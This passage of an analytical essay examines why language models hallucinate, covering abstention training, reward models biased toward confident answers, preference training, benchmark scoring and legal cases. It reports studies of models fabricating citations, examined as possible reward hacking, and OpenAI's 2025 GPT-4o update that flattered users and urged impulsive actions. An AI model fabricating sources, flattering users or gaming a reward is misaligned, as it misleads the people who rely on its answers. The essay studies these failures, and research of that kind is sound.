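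Using the penalty as a training reward could in principle also make the model better at distinguishing what it knows from what it does not. Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose during training in groups of responses where abstaining earned more than the average, and fell in groups that also contained a correct answer. The updates therefore raise abstention on some questions and lower it on others, and the network can do both only by finding something that distinguishes those questions. But the increases may outweigh the decreases. According to *KARL* (2026), groups containing only errors and abstentions dominate early in training, which can again lead the model to abstain on nearly every question.

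The most direct test of what such training adds comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They compared models trained with Wei and colleagues' method to the same models before that training, with an outside filter that withheld low-confidence answers. They set the filter so that both systems answered the same share of questions, and split the error rate among the answers given into parts:

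error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

- r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything.
- c is the share of questions that the system answers.
- G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of answers given.
- G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong.

In the worked example, r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.56, G_ans is zero and G_dis is 320/440, or 0.727. The formula gives 0.714 − 0 − 0.571 = 0.143, which is the 14% found above.

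Across three models and three sets of factual questions, G_dis averaged 84.3% for the trained models. A simple filter based on the probability of the answer's words reached only 59.5%. But a stronger filter, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 84.6% without any abstention training. The trained models' remaining advantage was better answers, with an average G_ans of about 5%.

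This suggests that the reward mostly taught the models to act on a signal that was already available. There is little sign that it gave them new information about which answers are wrong. The training is still useful because a trained model can abstain in a single response, while the stronger filter has to sample several.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone, using a right-or-wrong reward that suppresses abstention, and had a separate probe decide when to abstain. The error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with Wei and colleagues' method, though it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but a probe fitted afterwards largely made up for this. A developer could therefore keep an accuracy reward in training and still do well on a benchmark that penalises errors, provided the benchmark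 tests the model and probe together.

Rewards for accurate confidence have also improved calibration more than discrimination. In one experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), such a reward cut calibration error from 0.53 to 0.06 but raised AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.67. A reward for correctness alone also brought AUROC to 0.67. Damani and colleagues tested a combined reward that improved discrimination more, but it reached a similar AUROC of 0.69. Yona and colleagues note that training that taught models to confess deliberate safety violations did not teach them to confess hallucinations. They conjecture that models cannot report errors that they do not represent internally.

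Terven and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can improve the trade-off between how many questions a model answers and how often it is wrong, though they trained a separate selector to do it. They had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and marked each answer right or wrong. The selector, a second copy of the model with a small set of added weights, learned to predict those marks. On new TriviaQA questions, it accepted answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Selecting answers by the original model's calibrated P(True) score, its own estimate that an answer is correct, had allowed answers to 20.2% of questions, with 23.0% of them wrong. Per hundred questions, the selector gave about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between 4 and 5 wrong answers in both cases.

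Training the answering model itself with error penalties brought no consistent gain, but Terven and colleagues trained it on only 504 questions, so the result is better evidence about small training budgets than about penalties in general. The selector learned from answers marked right or wrong, which any benchmark grader can supply, so a developer whose model faced penalised scoring would have both a reason and the data to build one. The selector's improvement carried over only partly to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, where it still beat the P(True) filter but scored worse than a program that always abstains.

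## Human raters and automated graders that prefer confident answers

A model can have a usable signal of its own uncertainty and still learn to answer confidently if its training rewards confidence. When a question has an answer key, a program can calculate the reward. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers also rely on ratings from people or other models.

### From comparisons to rewards

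The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better one. The rater may be a person or another model.
3. Developers train a reward model on many such choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it gives an answer a single score instead of predicting the next word.
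4. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard quantity that step 3 minimises:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

R is the reward model's score, and σ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater picks the first answer. The best fit makes the gap equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that raters pick the first answer. If raters choose one kind of answer over another 60% of the time, the preferred kind scores higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41.

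Suppose users ask for obscure people's birthdays, and for each question a rater chooses between a date and "I don't know". The rater looks up a quarter of the birthdays, choosing the date if it is right and "I don't know" if it is wrong. For the rest, the rater chooses the date 80% of the time because it looks more helpful.

| Date offered | Chosen after a check | Chosen without a check | Chosen overall | Reward, if "I don't know" gets 0 |
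|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 80% | 85% | 1.73 |
| Wrong | 0% | 80% | 60% | 0.41 |

Ravikumar's formula gives these three rewards a confidence threshold of about −0.3. This is below the threshold of zero under binary grading, so even a date that is certain to be wrong scores higher than an abstention. The wrong date would stop scoring higher only if the rater checked more than 37.5% of the answers. A reward model that could not distinguish right dates from wrong ones would score both the same, and higher than "I don't know".

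None of these four steps uses a public benchmark. If every leaderboard began to deduct points for errors, existing reward models would still reflect the choices raters had already made. The reform could affect reward models indirectly if language models trained with them scored badly and developers traced the problem to the reward model.

### How raters treat doubt

The example assumes that raters favour a specific answer when they cannot check it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a bias in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of emphatic certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers.

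These differences are small, and raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) avoids this problem by generating answers that vary in assertiveness. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors.

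The bias nearly disappears when people can see the right answer. In an experiment in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people used reference answers to mark responses as correct or incorrect. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain responses, 87.3% for emphatic ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. But they were judging correctness, and might still have preferred the confident version if asked which response was better.

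### Reward models and automated judges

Reward models show a stronger bias than the comparisons they learn from. Zhou and colleagues tested the public reward model trained on those four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Leng and colleagues added a high confidence rating to one copy of an answer and a low rating to another. The reward models they tested consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, even when raters had originally rejected the answer.

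Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then leading a reward-model leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the rate at which the models scored it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

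None of these tests included a bare "I don't know". A reward model that marks down a hedged answer probably marks down an abstention too, since an abstention expresses doubt and gives no information, but that is an inference.

The bias against hedging is fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, then removed the component along the difference between the two averages before the model scored an answer. Afterwards the models still tended to prefer direct answers on questions where they could identify the right one, but preferred hedged answers where they could not. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

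The same method failed on a related bias. When a user's message suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing one component of the models' activity could not reduce this bias without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing other problems.

Automated judges are language models that grade answers for a benchmark or in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* gave five of them a question, a reference answer and an answer written by GPT-4. The table shows how often each judge accepted answers that people had marked correct.

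| Judge | Plain answer | Same answer with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The results vary too much to support a general conclusion about automated judges, and all five are now old. But they show that a benchmark can penalise doubt even when its written rule does not. For example, SimpleQA gives full credit for a hedged right answer only if the grader follows the benchmark's rules.

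Llama 3 70B was much less reliable when it compared two models' answers without a reference answer. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time when they were unhedged and 22.8% when they were hedged. That fits the human results, where the bias against hedging was negligible once people had the right answer.

### What this does to the trained model

A biased reward model matters only if the bias passes to the chatbot. Leng and colleagues tested this by training the same model twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with an adjusted one. They had adjusted it to reward high stated confidence on answers raters had chosen and low stated confidence on answers raters had rejected. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the chatbot to rate its confidence. The table gives calibration error for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly, with accuracy in brackets.

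| Training | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.093 (87.3%) | 0.208 (71.8%) | 0.461 (41.1%) |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.096 (90.4%) | 0.222 (77.5%) | 0.548 (44.1%) |
| Adjusted reward model | 0.027 (89.8%) | 0.121 (77.1%) | 0.399 (47.0%) |

The prompts were the same, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the reward model. This is good causal evidence that a reward model that scores confident answers higher can make a chatbot overstate its confidence. However, the evidence is about stated confidence, and the share of wrong answers barely changed on two of the three tests.

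Preference training can also make models more truthful. In Leng and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 8B, ordinary preference training without requests for confidence in the training prompts mostly improved calibration, although they describe such training as harmful to it. Across six datasets, each tested with and without written reasoning, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons and accuracy rose in 10. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 46.5% for direct answers but fell from 41.7% to 41.1% with written reasoning. For Mistral 7B, the changes in calibration were mostly small and included both improvements and declines.

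Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3 support the same conclusion, since abstention on unanswerable questions mostly rose during imitation and preference training. Raters' comparisons of answers can teach a model to avoid a falsehood when the raters recognise it, but their bias towards confidence is most harmful when they can't.

### Fake citations

Citations are a good test case because a rater can see at a glance that an answer has sources but needs time to check whether they exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied whether post-training teaches models to exploit this. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal would be a well-sourced answer, and the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced.

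Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation.

Twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, answered every question. They came from three model families: Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. The four from each family were the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version trained on preferences, and the final release.

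Each checkpoint received every question with four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. The 43,200 responses contained 40,840 citations. A program looked these up in databases, and a language model with web search then checked any that the program had not confirmed as real. A response counted as a fabrication if at least one of its citations was fake.

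For the real but rarely cited works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases, partly because base models seldom cite anything. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release.

Most of the increase came before preference training. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high as in the base models after imitation training, and 17 times as high both after preference training and in the final releases. The uncertainty ranges for the imitation and preference training figures overlap widely. No rater compares answers during imitation training, so rater bias cannot directly explain the largest increase. The example answers may have taught the models that good answers include references.

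The prompts had a large effect on fabrication:

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Asking for a longer answer had a much weaker effect than asking for citations. Among post-trained models, fabrication was 28.4 points higher when the prompt asked for citations.

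When Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, the difference between base and post-trained models shrank to 41.5 points. The earlier decrease among base models did not hold, because the added Qwen2.5-72B base model rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations. Much of the remaining effect came from post-trained models citing more works, which gives them more chances to include a fake one.

The study's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most steeply for real but rarely cited works, where a correct citation exists but the model probably hasn't memorised it. That would have suggested that models learn to fabricate in such cases in particular. The odds of fabrication for these works rose only 1.09 times as fast per training stage as for well-known works (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is consistent with no difference.

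The study first used twelve checkpoints, which gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so its null result was weak evidence. Fifteen checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01). Any difference is probably in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to imitate a careless rater. It scored responses on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the listed authors and venues seemed, but not on whether the citations existed. Trained on Tülu 3 responses and tested on OLMo 2, it preferred the final release to the base model in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure was about 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The model therefore rewarded quantity, and the experiment gives no evidence that realistic-looking details would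 raise a response's score. It also doesn't show how any developer's actual reward model treats citations.

Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has only learned to follow instructions could produce the same results, because it will supply two citations on request whether or not it knows any. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, as Leng and colleagues did for stated confidence, but Naboulsi only observed finished checkpoints.

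The measurements are also uncertain. On 150 citations that Naboulsi checked by hand, the automated pipeline was right about 72% of the time after weighting, and nobody else checked the hand labels. The gap between base and post-trained models is too large for errors of that size to erase, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

In a further experiment, a probe trained on Tülu 3 8B's internal activity separated fake citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on new questions, although a probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The model seems to have had a usable sign of fabrication that it was not trained to act on, which suggests that it could have done better.

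### What users need from an answer

Raters are supposed to stand in for users, but users face the consequences of a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues designed a game in which participants faced such consequences. Participants saw difficult questions about capital cities and either relied on an AI assistant's answer or chose to look it up. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking it up scored 0. A benchmark with an error penalty of 1 uses the same scoring, except that in the game the user, rather than the model, decides when to abstain.

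In the first version, participants saw only the opening words of each answer. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. A false answer stated plainly therefore misleads people about as much as one that begins "I'm certain".

Other groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time, though Zhou and colleagues had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth as likely spammers, which would raise that figure. In another group, the assistant confidently gave five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants scored 76% in the rounds where its confidence was misleading and only 86% in the others. When the assistant instead hedged five right answers, participants scored 66% in the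 misleading rounds but recovered to 98% in the others.

So the participants used hedges well, and unwarranted confidence did longer-lasting damage than unnecessary hedging. A rater who marks down every hedge poorly represents users who are harmed by these errors.

People also notice misleading confidence when asked about it. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people rate chatbot answers in sessions designed to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to +1, the answers averaged 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for being presented without deception. Nobody checked the answers, so these ratings are impressions, but they suggest that raters' verdicts depend partly on what they are asked.

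### Do instructions to raters count as scoring?

Kalai and colleagues' proposal concerns the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, but the instructions given to human raters and the prompts given to automated judges are also scoring rules. WildBench, for example, is a benchmark with a published rubric that tells an automated judge how to grade answers.

Fein and colleagues say a good rule should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. They do not say where "I don't know" belongs. It should rank below a right answer and above a direct wrong one, but how far from each depends on how harmful errors are. Benchmark designers make the same choice when they set an error penalty.

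New instructions could help even if raters checked no more answers than before. In the birthday example, raters looked up a quarter of the answers and chose the date in 80% of the rest. The table shows what happens if the instructions change only the 80% figure.

| Date chosen without a check | Reward for a right date | Reward for a wrong date | Best policy for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.73 | 0.41 | Always answer |
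| 50% | 0.51 | −0.51 | Answer if more than 50% sure |
| 0% | −1.10 | Very low | Always abstain |

If raters were told to prefer "I don't know" whenever they could not check an answer, the model would learn to abstain on everything. Having them toss a coin instead would set the confidence threshold at 50%, the same as an error penalty of 1, but only if the reward model can learn from the checked quarter of answers which dates are likely to be right. Otherwise, right and wrong dates get the same score, and checking more answers helps only if it enables the reward model to distinguish them.

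Corrections can also go too far. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, and developers chose training data to remove that bias. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models now penalise length so heavily that they sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. For automated judges, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that some prompt changes reduced the bias against hedges but did not remove it.

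Public voting leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena are harder to reform by either route. Visitors compare two anonymous answers, and their votes determine the ranking. Without an answer key, the leaderboard can't identify errors to penalise, and a visitor who doesn't know the answer is in the same position as the rater in the example. Developers can also use these votes to train reward models, which would carry any bias in the votes into training.

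If evaluation includes human raters and automated graders as well as benchmarks, the claim that scoring sustains hallucination becomes more plausible, but only because it now includes an explanation that used to compete with it. The reform needed also becomes much larger. Benchmark maintainers can publish a new rule for everyone at once, but rater instructions, stored comparisons and reward models are mostly internal to companies, and each company would have to change its own.

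## Commercial reasons to answer rather than abstain

Companies write their own rater instructions and training rewards, and they have to sell the resulting model. In September 2025, Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation that OpenAI's proposed fix for hallucination would be bad for business, because users would leave a chatbot that often declined to answer, and because a model that estimated its own uncertainty would cost more to run. Xing made the point more bluntly, saying "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," in a Science news story excerpted on Slashdot as *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

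If Xing is right, a developer could see its cautious model at the top of a reformed leaderboard and still release its less cautious one. The reform would then fail at the first step, because the new scoring rule would not change the developer's choice, however many benchmarks adopted it.

### Would users leave?

The Science story adds that losing users would be serious for OpenAI, which was still trying to grow and become profitable. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* asks why companies in a competitive market would adopt grading that exposes their products' flaws. But the same essay says there is a big prize for whoever builds a chatbot that doesn't make things up, so competition could also favour honesty.

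Neither piece gives figures on what people do after reading "I don't know", but companies could collect them. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which answers they prefer and how they use the product. A trial of two versions that differed only in how often they abstained would test Xing's first premise directly.

The public evidence is less direct and comes mostly from laboratory studies. In Zhou and colleagues' game, participants looked up most hedged answers elsewhere but kept relying on the assistant's unhedged ones. A company loses less when a user takes one question to a search engine than when it loses the customer. But the game had no rival assistant that always answered, and real users can switch to one.

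Companies have already sold models that often abstain on hard questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku left three quarters of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini left about half.

These releases are weaker evidence of how much abstention users will accept day to day, because SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard. If 5% of everyday questions were that hard, and a model abstained on half of those and none of the rest, its users would see "I don't know" 2.5% of the time. They might well tolerate that but abandon a model that declined a third of their questions.

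### What checking costs

The amount of computing needed to estimate uncertainty depends on the method. Sampling ten answers to a question and comparing them takes about ten times as much computing as writing one, which is a lot for a free chatbot. If a check that used less computing first picked out the most doubtful tenth of the questions, and the model wrote nine extra answers only for those, total computing would rise by about 90%.

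Other methods are much cheaper. A probe reads activity that the network has already produced, so it adds very little cost. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained with rewards to abstain was about as selective as repeated sampling, and it doesn't need to generate extra answers. The company pays for the training once, not with every question.

OpenAI also says that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. This compares the difficulty of the two tasks and gives no prices, but the results from probes and trained models fit it. Companies already pay for long written reasoning and web searches to make answers more accurate, so they accept higher running costs for a better product. Xing's second premise is true of repeated sampling, but it is a weak reason to expect companies to reject abstention altogether.

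### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user approval made a commercial model less honest. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy, or habit of telling users what they want to hear, to both training and the decision to launch. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

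Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to launch based on the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Flattery is only indirect evidence about hallucination. OpenAI reported no rise in factual errors, and endorsing a user's bad plan is different from inventing a birthday. The same mechanism could produce hallucinations if users gave a thumbs-down to "I don't know" more often than to false answers they didn't recognise as false. But users who recognise a false answer will probably give it a thumbs-down too, and OpenAI's account doesn't show which effect is larger.

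The episode also gives some support to the case for better tests. OpenAI let user approval decide the launch partly because no test measured the fault. It had hallucination tests, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. It later committed to treating hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, even when user trials go well. If it keeps that commitment, a single hallucination test could stop a release.

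OpenAI decided that the update had gone wrong after only about two days of monitoring. Hallucinations are harder to spot than flattery, so user feedback would correct them more slowly.

### Who pays for an invented citation

When users do discover a hallucination, they often bear the consequences themselves. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a document that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT, then stood by the citations when the other side objected. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, but did not fine OpenAI.

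The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It listed 1,455 decisions worldwide on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total grew by half in under five months, although some of the additions may be older decisions. Sanctions can also be much larger than in Mata. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports an order of more than $110,000 against two lawyers over 15 non-existent cases and eight false quotations.

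Such penalties give lawyers a reason to pay for a tool that abstains, but they have less effect on people who represent themselves. These people account for most of the US cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison quotes. Many of them depend on free or cheap chatbots and have little influence over what chatbot companies build.

Other businesses have lost money too. Voss reports that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly A$440,000 price of a government review because the review contained invented academic citations and a made-up quotation. A consultancy in that position has a reason to choose its next AI tool by error rate, but one refund is weak evidence that buyers do so.

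Even tools made for professionals have had high error rates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although they retrieved documents before answering. Law firms have more to lose from a false citation than almost any other customer, so demand for accuracy was evidently not enough to prevent these errors. One possible reason is that a firm can't easily measure a product's error rate before buying it.

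### When courts hold the company responsible

A company has a more direct reason to avoid false statements if it is liable for them. An early American ruling was reassuring for developers. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a user that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Benesch, it found that the text had no defamatory meaning and that OpenAI lacked the state of mind that defamation requires.

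The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT hallucinates. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if these warnings are enough to defeat a claim, such lawsuits have no future. A company would then have little legal reason to make its models abstain, because displaying a warning costs far less.

A year later, a German court rejected a similar defence. Google's search page had shown an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results, that accused a publishing house of scams and subscription traps. On 28 May 2026 the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held that the summary was Google's own statement. Among other things, the summary linked the publisher to another company, a connection that appeared on none of the listed web pages.

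Google argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The order forbids Google to repeat the accusations and allows fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It is an interim injunction and awards no damages, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. The court did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained and Google still had not compared the summary with its sources. If the duty begins only with a complaint, a company can let its model keep guessing and fix the answers that people object to.

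Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided a trademark case in Google's favour over summaries that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the summaries stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to its source. The two cases involve different areas of law, but both suggest that a company is safer when its summaries add nothing to their sources.

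American courts may yet become less forgiving. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to continue suing Google over false claims by Bard, its earlier chatbot, that he had committed sexual assault. The judge did not decide whether Google is liable, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $100 million from Google over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company. Customers cancelled contracts after the false statement, according to Quinn Emanuel, another law firm.

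Even repeated wins for the plaintiffs would affect only some hallucinations. Defamation law concerns false statements that damage a reputation, and a wrong birthday or an invented book title rarely does. A company could reduce its legal risk by making its model careful about accusations while letting it guess about everything else.

### OpenAI's ranking of answers

OpenAI's own rules for its models already put abstention above error. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gave this order in its October 2025 version:

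confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

This adds "I don't know" to Fein and colleagues' order of preference for reward models. A developer that followed it could not choose its models by accuracy alone.

But the ranking doesn't determine how cautious a model should be. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 and a confident wrong one −1. An abstention could be worth 0.9 or −0.9 without changing the order, but the confidence threshold for answering would be 95% in the first case and 5% in the second. The *Model Spec* asks for more caution where a mistake could do serious harm, which implies a threshold that varies with the question. It also tells models not to state their confidence as a percentage unless someone asks, so by default users would not see the kind of figure Damani and colleagues trained their model to give.

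This part of the document is a guideline, a default that other instructions can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 revision added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. But a written rule guarantees little by itself. The *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### How the incentive differs between products

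Ravikumar's threshold formula can also describe what is best for a seller. Let a right answer be worth 1 to the company, let an abstention cost it a, and let a wrong answer cost it e on average, counting errors that nobody notices as free. The company does best if its model answers whenever the chance of being right exceeds

(e − a)/(1 + e)

The table applies this to three products, with hypothetical costs.

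| Product | Cost of an abstention (a) | Average cost of an error (e) | Best threshold for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | 0.3 | 0.2 | Below zero, so always answer |
| Summary above search results | 0 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Legal research tool | 0.3 | 9 | 87% |

Xing's argument fits the chatbot, whose users may leave when it abstains and often fail to notice when it is wrong. A search engine loses almost nothing by abstaining, because it can leave out the summary and still show its links. The Munich court made a related point when it said that people can use a search engine perfectly well without AI summaries. A lawyer fined for citing a case that a legal tool invented may cancel the subscription and warn colleagues. But the error rates that Magesh and colleagues found suggest that errors have hurt the makers of legal tools less than the table assumes.

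Changing how benchmarks are scored doesn't change these costs if customers never see the scores. A chatbot company would then still earn more from the model that guesses. But if published error rates, bad press or court rulings raised the average cost of an error from 0.2 to 1, the company's best threshold would rise from below zero to 35%. The company can also reduce the cost of abstentions by having the model admit it doesn't know and then run a search or offer a guess labelled as one, which gives people less reason to leave. If that cut the cost of an abstention from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold would be 8% even if an error still cost 0.2.

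Commercial pressure therefore limits scoring reform in consumer chat, where a company may accept a worse score to keep its users, but it could reinforce the reform in professional tools. Law firms and consultancies already have reasons to want fewer false answers, and a benchmark that penalised errors would let them compare products before they buy.

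## Stating the penalty in the question: the proposed reform and its test

A benchmark that penalises wrong answers has to set the size of the penalty, and no single size suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an abbreviation does less harm than inventing the number of people a lift can carry. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic used a "net score" in 2026 that deducted one point for each wrong answer, which implies a confidence threshold of 50% for every question. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold arguably better than zero, but wrong for many uses.

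They propose writing the scoring rule into the question. They call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear how errors and abstentions count, and "closed rubric" if it does not. They also propose making this change to the main benchmarks, on which developers already compete, instead of adding more hallucination tests.

### Two ways to state the same rule

A question can state the rule either as a penalty for errors, L, or as the equivalent credit for abstaining, t = L/(1 + L). Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer. With a penalty of 3, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. With the equivalent credit, answering earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0.75. Either way the model should answer, because its confidence is slightly above the 75% threshold. The table shows the same calculation for the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues tested.

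| Penalty L | Credit t | Answer or abstain, with the penalty | Answer or abstain, with the credit | Better choice at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 or 0 | 0.80 or 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 or 0 | 0.80 or 0.50 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 or 0 | 0.80 or 0.75 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.00 or 0 | 0.80 or 0.90 | Abstain |

In their experiment, Kalai and colleagues chose to give credit for abstaining because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives the exact wording, which appears in brackets after the question. For t = 0.75, it includes both an instruction, "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", and a scoring rule that gives 75% credit for abstaining.

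### Why a hidden penalty leaves no single best model

If the question does not state the penalty, a model has to use the same level of caution whatever the penalty is. For example, suppose a model is 95% sure of its answers to 40 out of 100 questions, 60% sure of 30 and 20% sure of the other 30, and its confidence is accurate. The table gives its expected total score under three fixed policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
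|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | **62** | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| Answer if at least 60% sure | 56 | 14 | 56 | **42** | 14 | −70 |
| Answer if at least 95% sure | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | **32** | **20** |

Each policy is best at some penalty but not at every one, so a benchmark that hides its penalty ranks models partly by how well their caution happens to match the penalty its designers chose. If the question states the penalty, a model could choose the best policy each time and score 62, 42, 32 and 20. Running a benchmark at several stated penalties therefore tests both what a model knows and whether it can adjust its caution.

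### Changing benchmarks that already exist

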